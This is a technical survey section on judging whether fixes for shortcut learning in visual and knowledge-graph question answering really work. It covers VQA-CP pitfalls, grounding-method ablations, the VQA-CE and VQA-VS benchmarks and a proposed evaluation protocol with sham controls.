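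### Errors in the model, the graph and the benchmark

Besides spurious relations, wrong answers on a KGQA benchmark can come from a model misreading the facts, a graph missing one of them, or a benchmark answer that is itself wrong or out of date. Faulty benchmark answers can distort tests of a filter. If a benchmark lists the host as the nominee, a system that uses the shortcut scores higher on that question than one that doesn't.

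Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSEVAL*, separate the first two causes. They collected errors that GPT-5.2 made on existing benchmarks, including ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions require several relations in a graph. GPT-5.2 then examined each error to find the step that failed and the reason. The program turns each error into new questions in one of two ways:

- If a fact was missing, the new question keeps the same source but still depends on the missing fact.
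- If the facts were sufficient but the model misread them, the program writes a fictional source with invented entities. It includes a distractor that leads to a plausible wrong answer if the model skips the difficult step.

The second kind of question is useful for testing a filter because its invented entities prevent the model from answering from memory. One could invent a show whose host and nominee are different people and check which one the system names. But the diagnosis assumes the benchmark's answer is correct. When GPT-5.2 is right and the benchmark is wrong, the procedure starts by looking for a failure that didn't happen. Two automatic reviews of the new questions may catch some of these cases.

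Canedo drew the questions with one or two hops from the LC-QuAD 2.0 benchmark and all the longer ones from QALD-10. The 50 facts contained the complete answer for 76 of the 82 LC-QuAD questions but for only 16 of the 43 QALD questions. With correct facts, the models averaged 0.710 on LC-QuAD and 0.270 on QALD. The benchmark is a confounder because it determines both the number of hops and how often the complete answer is available, and Canedo warns against attributing the difference in scores to the number of hops.

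Auditing a sample of answers by hand can separate these causes. For each question, the auditor checks whether the listed answer is true, whether the graph contains the facts that lead to it, and whether the system followed the relation the question asks about. The sample should include correct answers, because a system can follow the wrong relation and still reach the right person, as with show A.

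## How to judge whether a fix worked

A higher score on VQA-CP is the main evidence for many of the VQA remedies in the previous sections. But a method can exploit the dataset's shift in answers without using the image any better. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* identifies three faults in how researchers have used the dataset:

- Many methods relied on knowledge of how the split works, namely that common training answers become rare in the test and rare ones become common.
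- VQA-CP has no official validation set, so researchers used the test set to choose settings and to decide when to stop training.
- To check that a method still worked on ordinary data, researchers retrained it on VQA v2. The two scores therefore came from two different trained models.

### Guessing the opposite

Suppose 90% of the training answers to one type of yes/no question are "yes", but only 10% of the test answers are. A program that guesses at random in the training proportions answers "yes" 90% of the time, so it is right on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the test questions.

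Another program, which also ignores the image, can exploit the reversal by weighting each answer by the inverse of its training frequency. The weights for "yes" and "no" are 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, a ratio of 1 to 9, so the program answers "yes" 10% of the time and scores 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%.

| Guessing rule | Same statistics as training | Reversed statistics | Retrained and tested on balanced answers |
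|---|---|---|---|
| Training proportions | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| Inverse proportions | 18% | 82% | 50% |

Retraining is a poor check, as the last column shows. The answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so the trick has little to invert and does hardly any visible damage. The damage appears only if the model trained on the skewed data also answers new questions that have the same skew.

Results on real data are much like those in the example. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* reports that inverted guessing, using only the first words of each question, scored 83.25% on VQA-CP's yes-or-no questions, higher than any published method in the comparison. The table also includes two modified versions of UpDn, one that gives its second choice instead of its first and one that adds a penalty based on random images. The in-distribution column uses 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training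 set.

| Method | In-distribution, held out | VQA-CP test, all | Yes or no | Number | Other | Retrained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 64.73% | 38.82% | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 59.93% |
| Inverted guessing | 24.35% | 31.81% | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 27.52% |
| UpDn's second choice | 30.90% | 40.61% | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 31.84% |
| Random images, weight 5 | 59.28% | 51.15% | 75.06% | 24.30% | 45.99% | 59.22% |
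| Random images, weight 12 | 54.24% | 55.37% | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 57.24% |

Using UpDn's second-choice answer instead of its first nearly doubled accuracy on yes-or-no questions and raised the overall test score, but cut in-distribution accuracy by more than half. Guessing fails only on "other" questions, because they have too many possible answers.

### The random-image regularizer

A regularizer is an extra term in the training loss. This one works as follows:

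1. Pair each training question $q$ with an image $\tilde v$ that belongs to another question.
2. Compute the probability that the network gives to the original correct answer $a$ when it receives this wrong image.
3. Add that probability to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}}(q, v, a) + \lambda\, p(a \mid q, \tilde v)$$

If the question is "What color are the bananas?" and the wrong image shows a bus, a high probability for "yellow" must come from the question, and the penalty discourages it. But probabilities sum to 1, so lowering the probability of one answer raises that of others, and a yes-or-no question has only one serious alternative. Where "no" is the usual training answer, the penalty pushes the network toward "yes", which raises its score on VQA-CP.

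Raising the weight from 5 to 12 increased test accuracy from 51.15% to 55.37% and reduced in-distribution accuracy from 59.28% to 54.24%. The test gain came entirely from yes-or-no and number questions, since accuracy on the others fell by 1.8 points. Whether the higher weight is worthwhile depends on the data the model will meet. If a share $s$ of future questions resembles the VQA-CP test and the rest resemble the training data, the higher weight helps only if

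$$4.22\, s > 5.04\,(1 - s),$$

which means that $s$ must exceed 54%.

Most of the loss in accuracy doesn't show up when the model is retrained on VQA v2. There, the weight of 12 lowered accuracy by 2.7 points compared with plain UpDn, but on the held-out questions the drop was 10.5 points. The two versions of CF-VQA showed a similar trade-off on Niu and colleagues' held-out questions.

Training and testing only on "other" questions gives clearer results. With a weight of 4, the regularizer raised test accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered in-distribution accuracy from 59.14% to 56.89%. In the same comparison, unshuffling, which divides the training data into several environments, gained 4.7 points on the test and lost only 0.8 on in-distribution questions, although it started from a weaker base model. Its gain is less easily explained by inverted guessing, but it still depends on grouping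 questions in a way that suits VQA-CP.

### Training on relevant, irrelevant and random regions

A method can also raise accuracy for a reason other than the one its designers give. *Visual grounding* methods are a well-studied example. They train a model to base its answer on the image regions that matter for the question, usually with human annotations.

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced HINT, a method that uses attention maps from people who received a blurred photograph and sharpened parts of it until they could answer. The maps cover about 6% of the VQA data. HINT ranks the detected regions by human attention and by how strongly the correct answer's score responds to each region's features. It penalizes every pair of regions that the two rankings order differently. If people relied on the bananas more than on a price sign, but the network's sensitivities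 are 0.2 for the bananas and 0.5 for the sign, the penalty is the difference, 0.3. HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP by 7 points, to 46.7%.

In an example from *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019), a network attends to the banana a man is eating but answers "hot dog", which is more common in training. Self-critical reasoning (SCR) first makes the correct answer depend more on the important object. If a wrong answer still scores higher, a penalty makes that answer depend less on the same object. SCR reached 49.5% with regions derived from people's written explanations, and 48.5% with regions derived only from the nouns in the question and answer. The small difference was an early sign that the human guidance might not matter much.

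Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this directly in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They trained both methods on the relevant regions, on the irrelevant regions (by inverting the human scores), and on regions with random scores. In one version, the random scores changed after every pass through the data, so the network couldn't learn to rely on the same wrong regions. The table shows averages over five runs.

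| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CP v2 | SCR, VQA-CP v2 | HINT, VQA v2 | SCR, VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain UpDn) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

The versions of each method differ by at most 0.2 points on VQA-CP, which is not statistically significant. So the human guidance can't explain the gain of 8 or 9 points in overall accuracy.

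Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the guidance with a penalty that uses no image cues. Alongside the usual training on the correct answers, the penalty trains the network to give every answer a score of zero, so it contains no information about which answer is right or which image region matters. If the two losses have equal weight, the ideal score for a correct answer drops from 1 to 0.5 and the ideal score for a wrong answer stays at 0. When they applied the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data, the network still reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP.

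The reversal is again the likely explanation, because "no" is the more common answer in the VQA-CP training set and "yes" is more common in the test set. Anything that weakens what the network learned about "no" will therefore help on the test set. With relevant regions, HINT raised yes-or-no accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2%, and SCR raised it to 70.3%. Neither method raised accuracy by more than 2 points on number questions or 1 point on "other" questions. All versions also had lower accuracy than plain UpDn on the training set.

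Although the overall scores were equal, SCR scored 48.0% on "other" questions with relevant regions, 46.4% with irrelevant ones and 45.1% with random ones. The order was reversed on yes-or-no questions. Relevant regions may therefore have helped on questions whose answers are hard to guess, but a model trained with the simple penalty, which uses no image cues, scored 47.8% on "other" questions, so the benefit over that penalty was negligible.

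Shrestha and colleagues also checked whether the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant. It was for 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's. Both figures were higher than for the versions trained on wrong regions, so human guidance improved grounding somewhat without improving accuracy.

The choice of annotated questions may have given HINT and SCR an advantage. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* notes that the answer distribution of these questions is closer to that of the VQA-CP test set than the rest of the training set's is. The versions with wrong regions used the same questions and would share this advantage. The penalty without image cues also produced the gain when applied to an arbitrary 1% of the data, so the gain doesn't require this advantage.

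### Grounding methods that pass the test

These results don't show that grounding is useless, only that two methods did not work for the stated reason. VisFIS, a later method by Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, passes the same test. It trains a network to do four things in addition to answering ordinary questions:

- answer correctly when it receives only the important regions
- be uncertain when it receives only the unimportant ones
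- give the unimportant regions no influence on the answer
- rank regions by importance as people do

The tests used UpDn on three datasets, each with a shift in the answer distribution like the one in VQA-CP. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes whose relevant objects are known exactly. Ying and colleagues chose settings using in-distribution data, and on VQA-HAT they tested only "other" questions. The table shows accuracy after the shift.

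| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.80% | 31.80% | 28.76% |
| Random regions removed | 39.08% | 31.65% | 29.34% |
| HINT's ranking loss | 37.96% | 31.99% | 27.38% |
| SCR's ranking loss | 37.31% | 31.61% | 28.26% |
| VisFIS | 43.78% | 34.88% | 31.21% |
| VisFIS with random importance scores | 33.28% | 29.93% | 27.51% |

VisFIS also raised in-distribution accuracy on all three datasets, so it didn't improve one kind of accuracy by lowering another. The gains of HINT and SCR mostly disappeared under these conditions.

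In the last row, random importance scores reduced accuracy below that of ordinary training, probably because they taught the network to ignore regions that it needed. VisFIS's 10.5-point lead over its random version on CLEVR-XAI shows that the content of the guidance matters, but it overstates the benefit. The fair estimate is the 4.7-point lead over the best version without human guidance.

Poor guidance may also have held back the earlier methods. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the object detector had captured all the relevant information for only 30% of the training questions in their GQA experiments. If the detector labels a cow as a horse, a grounding method teaches the network to answer "cow" from a region labelled "horse". Matching regions by position alone marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as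 relevant, but only 2.6 had the right content.

Reich and Schultz used GQA's annotations to correct the training features, then tested on questions for which the detector had found all the relevant content. On the test with shifted answers, VisFIS's lead over ordinary training grew from 1.7 points with the original features to 6.3 with the corrected ones. HINT went from 1.1 points below ordinary training to 1.6 above it. On VQA-HAT, which has sparser annotations and less literal questions, the same correction had no consistent benefit. The GQA result is a reason to check the input features before rejecting a method, but few datasets have the annotations needed to correct them.

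Better grounding scores don't replace a test on shifted data. Across many UpDn models trained on CLEVR-XAI, in-distribution accuracy correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on shifted data. Ying and colleagues found that adding their measures of correct reasoning, such as whether a model still answers correctly from the important regions alone, did not help predict accuracy after the shift. They also found that a convincing explanation indicated a correct answer only if it was *faithful*, meaning that the highlighted regions determined the output, so a sensible-looking attention map is weak evidence that a fix worked.

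### How models pass shifted tests without grounding

A model can answer questions correctly on a test with shifted answers without using the relevant part of the image. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that on four such tests, models answered 28% to 40% of all questions correctly even though their answers did not depend on the relevant objects. On GQA-CP-large, UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, and about two thirds of those answers did not depend on the relevant objects.

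Reich and Schultz's stricter test, GQA-AUG, keeps the question and changes the object. If the answer is "cat", they edit the model's input so that the cat becomes a dog or a bird, which changes the correct answer. UpDn scored 40.1% on the original inputs and 16.3% on the edited ones, where only 3.7% of its answers were correct without being grounded. When they trained UpDn on corrected features, its score on the edited inputs rose to 64.4%, with no change to the distribution of training answers. These edits apply to lists of detected objects, so they don't transfer directly to models that process photographs, but an edited or new photograph can serve the same purpose.

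### Whether gains carry over to other shortcuts

A fix could remove the spurious correlation that VQA-CP tests but leave others in place. For example, the model might still answer "tennis" whenever a question about sport comes with a picture of a racket.

Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, built VQA-CE, short for counterexamples, to test for such links. The procedure has three steps:

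1. List the words in each VQA v2 training question and the objects that a detector finds in the image.
2. Search for combinations that predict an answer. A rule must match at least about eight training examples and be right for at least 30% of them. The search found about 1.1 million rules, of which some 90% combine words with objects.
3. Apply the rules to the validation questions. The 63,298 questions for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer are the counterexamples. Another 147,681 are "easy", because at least one rule gives the right answer.

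A fix can be tested on counterexamples, which are questions where a rule that usually works in training gives the wrong answer. For example, one rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It is right 98% of the time in training, but it fails on a question about a sports field in the background, which is for soccer. This test works on any model trained on VQA v2 without retraining, which avoids one of the problems with how VQA-CP is used.

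The table shows UpDn with several remedies. Dancette and colleagues reimplemented the methods, so some scores differ from those given earlier.

| Training | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2, all | Counterexamples | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.74% | 63.52% | 33.91% | 76.69% |
| RUBi | 44.23% | 61.88% | 32.25% | 75.03% |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 52.05% | 61.15% | 34.26% | 73.12% |
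| The same with CSS | 58.95% | 53.55% | 34.36% | 62.08% |
| Random images | 55.37% | 63.34% | 34.41% | 76.21% |

The seven remedies in the full comparison changed accuracy on the counterexamples by between −1.66 and +0.50 points. CSS with Learned-Mixin gained 19 points on VQA-CP but less than half a point on the counterexamples, and it lost almost 15 points on the easy questions. ViLBERT, a larger pretrained network with no remedy, reached 39.2% on the counterexamples.

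Part of the contrast arises because the training data in VQA v2 is more balanced than in VQA-CP, so remedies for the language prior have less to correct. The counterexamples also have rarer answers and may be harder for other reasons, so UpDn's low score on them doesn't by itself measure its use of shortcuts. Comparing versions of UpDn avoids that problem because they all answer the same questions.

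VQA-VS ("varying shortcuts") covers nine kinds of shortcut. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) split VQA v2 at random into training, validation and test sets. They then grouped the test questions in nine ways, for example by prefix, by keyword (the word most strongly associated with the answer), by the most strongly associated object, or by combinations of these. From each group with a skewed answer distribution, they took the questions with rare answers. For example, if most questions with the keyword "grass" have the answer "green", a question whose answer is "brown" goes into the keyword test.

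The same model takes all nine tests and an in-distribution test. SSL, a self-supervised method, uses an additional training task to balance the data.

| Training of UpDn | Prefix | Keyword | Object | Mean of nine tests | In-distribution | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.43% | 45.10% | 33.39% | 46.80% | 65.20% | 41.57% |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 33.36% | 43.97% | 33.72% | 45.85% | 56.89% | 52.01% |
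| SSL | 31.41% | 43.97% | 32.45% | 45.62% | 64.81% | 57.59% |

Learned-Mixin gained 10 points on VQA-CP, but its average over the nine tests fell by 1 point and its in-distribution accuracy by 8. Even on the prefix test, which targets the same link as VQA-CP, it gained less than a point. RUBi lowered S-MRL's average over the nine tests from 42.7% to 38.7%. The tests overlap (79% of the prefix questions are also in the object test), so their results aren't independent.

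LXMERT did best, averaging 53.7%. Si and colleagues attribute this to its better representations of images and text, but LXMERT is usually pretrained on VQA v2, which may again have inflated the score.

VQA-VS also shows that choosing a checkpoint on the test data can make a method appear to work. SSL beat plain UpDn by 0.24 points when Si and colleagues picked the training checkpoint with the best accuracy on the shifted tests, but was 1.18 points worse than UpDn when they picked it by in-distribution validation accuracy.

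### A protocol

The following procedure guards against each of these problems. The first five steps apply to any trained VQA or KGQA model.

1. **Use one model for both tests.** Hold out a random part of the training data, such as the 8,000 questions from VQA-CP, and test the same trained model on these and on the shifted test. With 8,000 questions and an accuracy near 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.1 points, so a smaller loss needs a larger set or a question-by-question comparison of the two models.
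2. **Choose settings without the shifted test.** The held-out questions can serve for this if a further set remains for the final in-distribution score. Tune the baseline as carefully as the remedy. If a remedy has an adjustable strength, report results for several values, since the trade-off matters more than the best point on it.
3. **Separate the answer types.** Report yes-or-no, number and "other" questions separately and include inverted guessing as a baseline. On VQA-CP, the "other" questions deserve the most weight. For KGQA, separate questions by relation and number of hops.
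4. **Train several times with different random seeds.** Cornille and colleagues' retraining turned a reported lead for DeVLBert into a deficit on one task. Report the average and the spread, including for the baseline.
5. **Build a sham version.** This works like a placebo. It keeps the added parameters, training time and data, but removes the part that is supposed to be causal.
6. **Test a second kind of bias.** A remedy for the language prior should also take VQA-CE or VQA-VS, and ideally a test with edited images. A KGQA filter designed for a misleading relation should also face missing facts and unfamiliar relations.

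What the sham version should look like depends on the remedy:

| Remedy | Sham version |
|---|---|
| Attention over a dictionary of training features | The same module with a dictionary of random vectors or unrelated images |
| Back-door adjustment with groups | The same calculation with the images assigned to groups at random |
| Subtraction of a question-only branch | Subtraction of that branch's scores for a different question |
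| Counterfactual training examples | The same number of edits to irrelevant objects, with the answers unchanged |
| Filter for a knowledge graph | Deletion of the same number of facts, chosen at random or by a plain relevance score |
| Several counterfactual prompts | The same number of ordinary attempts, combined in the same way |

If the sham version does as well as the real one, the causal explanation is wrong, even if the method is useful. If the sham does worse, the component's content matters, but that doesn't prove that the component removes confounding. As in the proposed test of CATT, the real version's lead should also be larger on shifted data, ideally for more than one kind of shift.

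A fall in training accuracy is harder to interpret. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a properly grounded model would not need to lose much training accuracy. But a network can reach high training accuracy by memorizing exceptions, as with Waterbirds, and losing the accuracy gained that way would do no harm. Accuracy on the held-out questions is a clearer measure of whether a remedy has damaged anything useful.

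### Multimodal language models with unknown training data

Outsiders cannot tell which questions match the statistics of a multimodal language model's training data, but an evaluator can use the model's own behavior instead. As with ViSiP-Bench, the evaluator first records the model's answer to each question without the image, here over several tries, and then groups the questions by whether that answer is right. A fix should improve accuracy with the image where the prior misleads the model, without reducing it much where the prior is right.

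Suppose the blind answer is right for 600 of 1,000 questions and wrong for 400, and a remedy has these invented results:

| | Blind answer right (600) | Blind answer wrong (400) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 570 correct (95%) | 240 correct (60%) | 81.0% |
| After | 510 correct (85%) | 312 correct (78%) | 82.2% |

The overall score rises by 1.2 points, but the groups show that the remedy fixed many errors caused by the prior and introduced almost as many new ones, as the random-image regularizer did. Both rows must use the groups from the *unmodified* model, because a remedy may also change the blind answers. It is better to form the groups from blind answers than from mistakes made with the image, since some of those mistakes would disappear by chance on a second try.

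Inverted guessing can raise scores here too. On a two-option test where the obvious answer is always wrong, a model that always rejects it scores 100%. With four options, rejecting it and guessing among the rest gives 33% instead of 25%. The test therefore also needs matching items where the obvious answer is correct, such as yellow bananas alongside green ones. Shuffling the options and reporting the share of "yes" answers would expose other simple preferences.

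The other steps change as follows:

- **Held-out data.** If the remedy involves fine-tuning, its own training data are known and part of them can serve as the in-distribution check. A broad set of ordinary questions should accompany it, because fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new data don't cover.
- **New images.** Public benchmarks may be in the pretraining data. Private photographs, or edited ones made after the model's release, reduce this risk. Edited photographs again need a control question whose answer stays the same.
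- **Repeated runs.** When a remedy changes only the prompt or the decoding, repeated samples and several wordings of the prompt take the place of training seeds. The baseline should use greedy decoding as well as sampling, since Yin and colleagues traced much of the benefit of contrastive decoding to that difference.
- **Sham versions.** A prompt that warns about misleading objects needs a comparison with an equally long prompt that simply asks for care. Contrastive decoding needs one with random corrections of similar size, and fine-tuning on counterexamples needs one with the same number of ordinary questions.
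- **A second bias.** A remedy developed on objects that usually appear together could face questions about relative size, or scenes that defy common sense. For fine-tuning, whole types of correlation should stay out of the training data, as in the SpuriVerse experiments.

An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can use these tests to measure how the model's behavior changes, but not to determine whether a particular causal mechanism produced the change. A developer who can retrain the model can also train the sham version in the same way.
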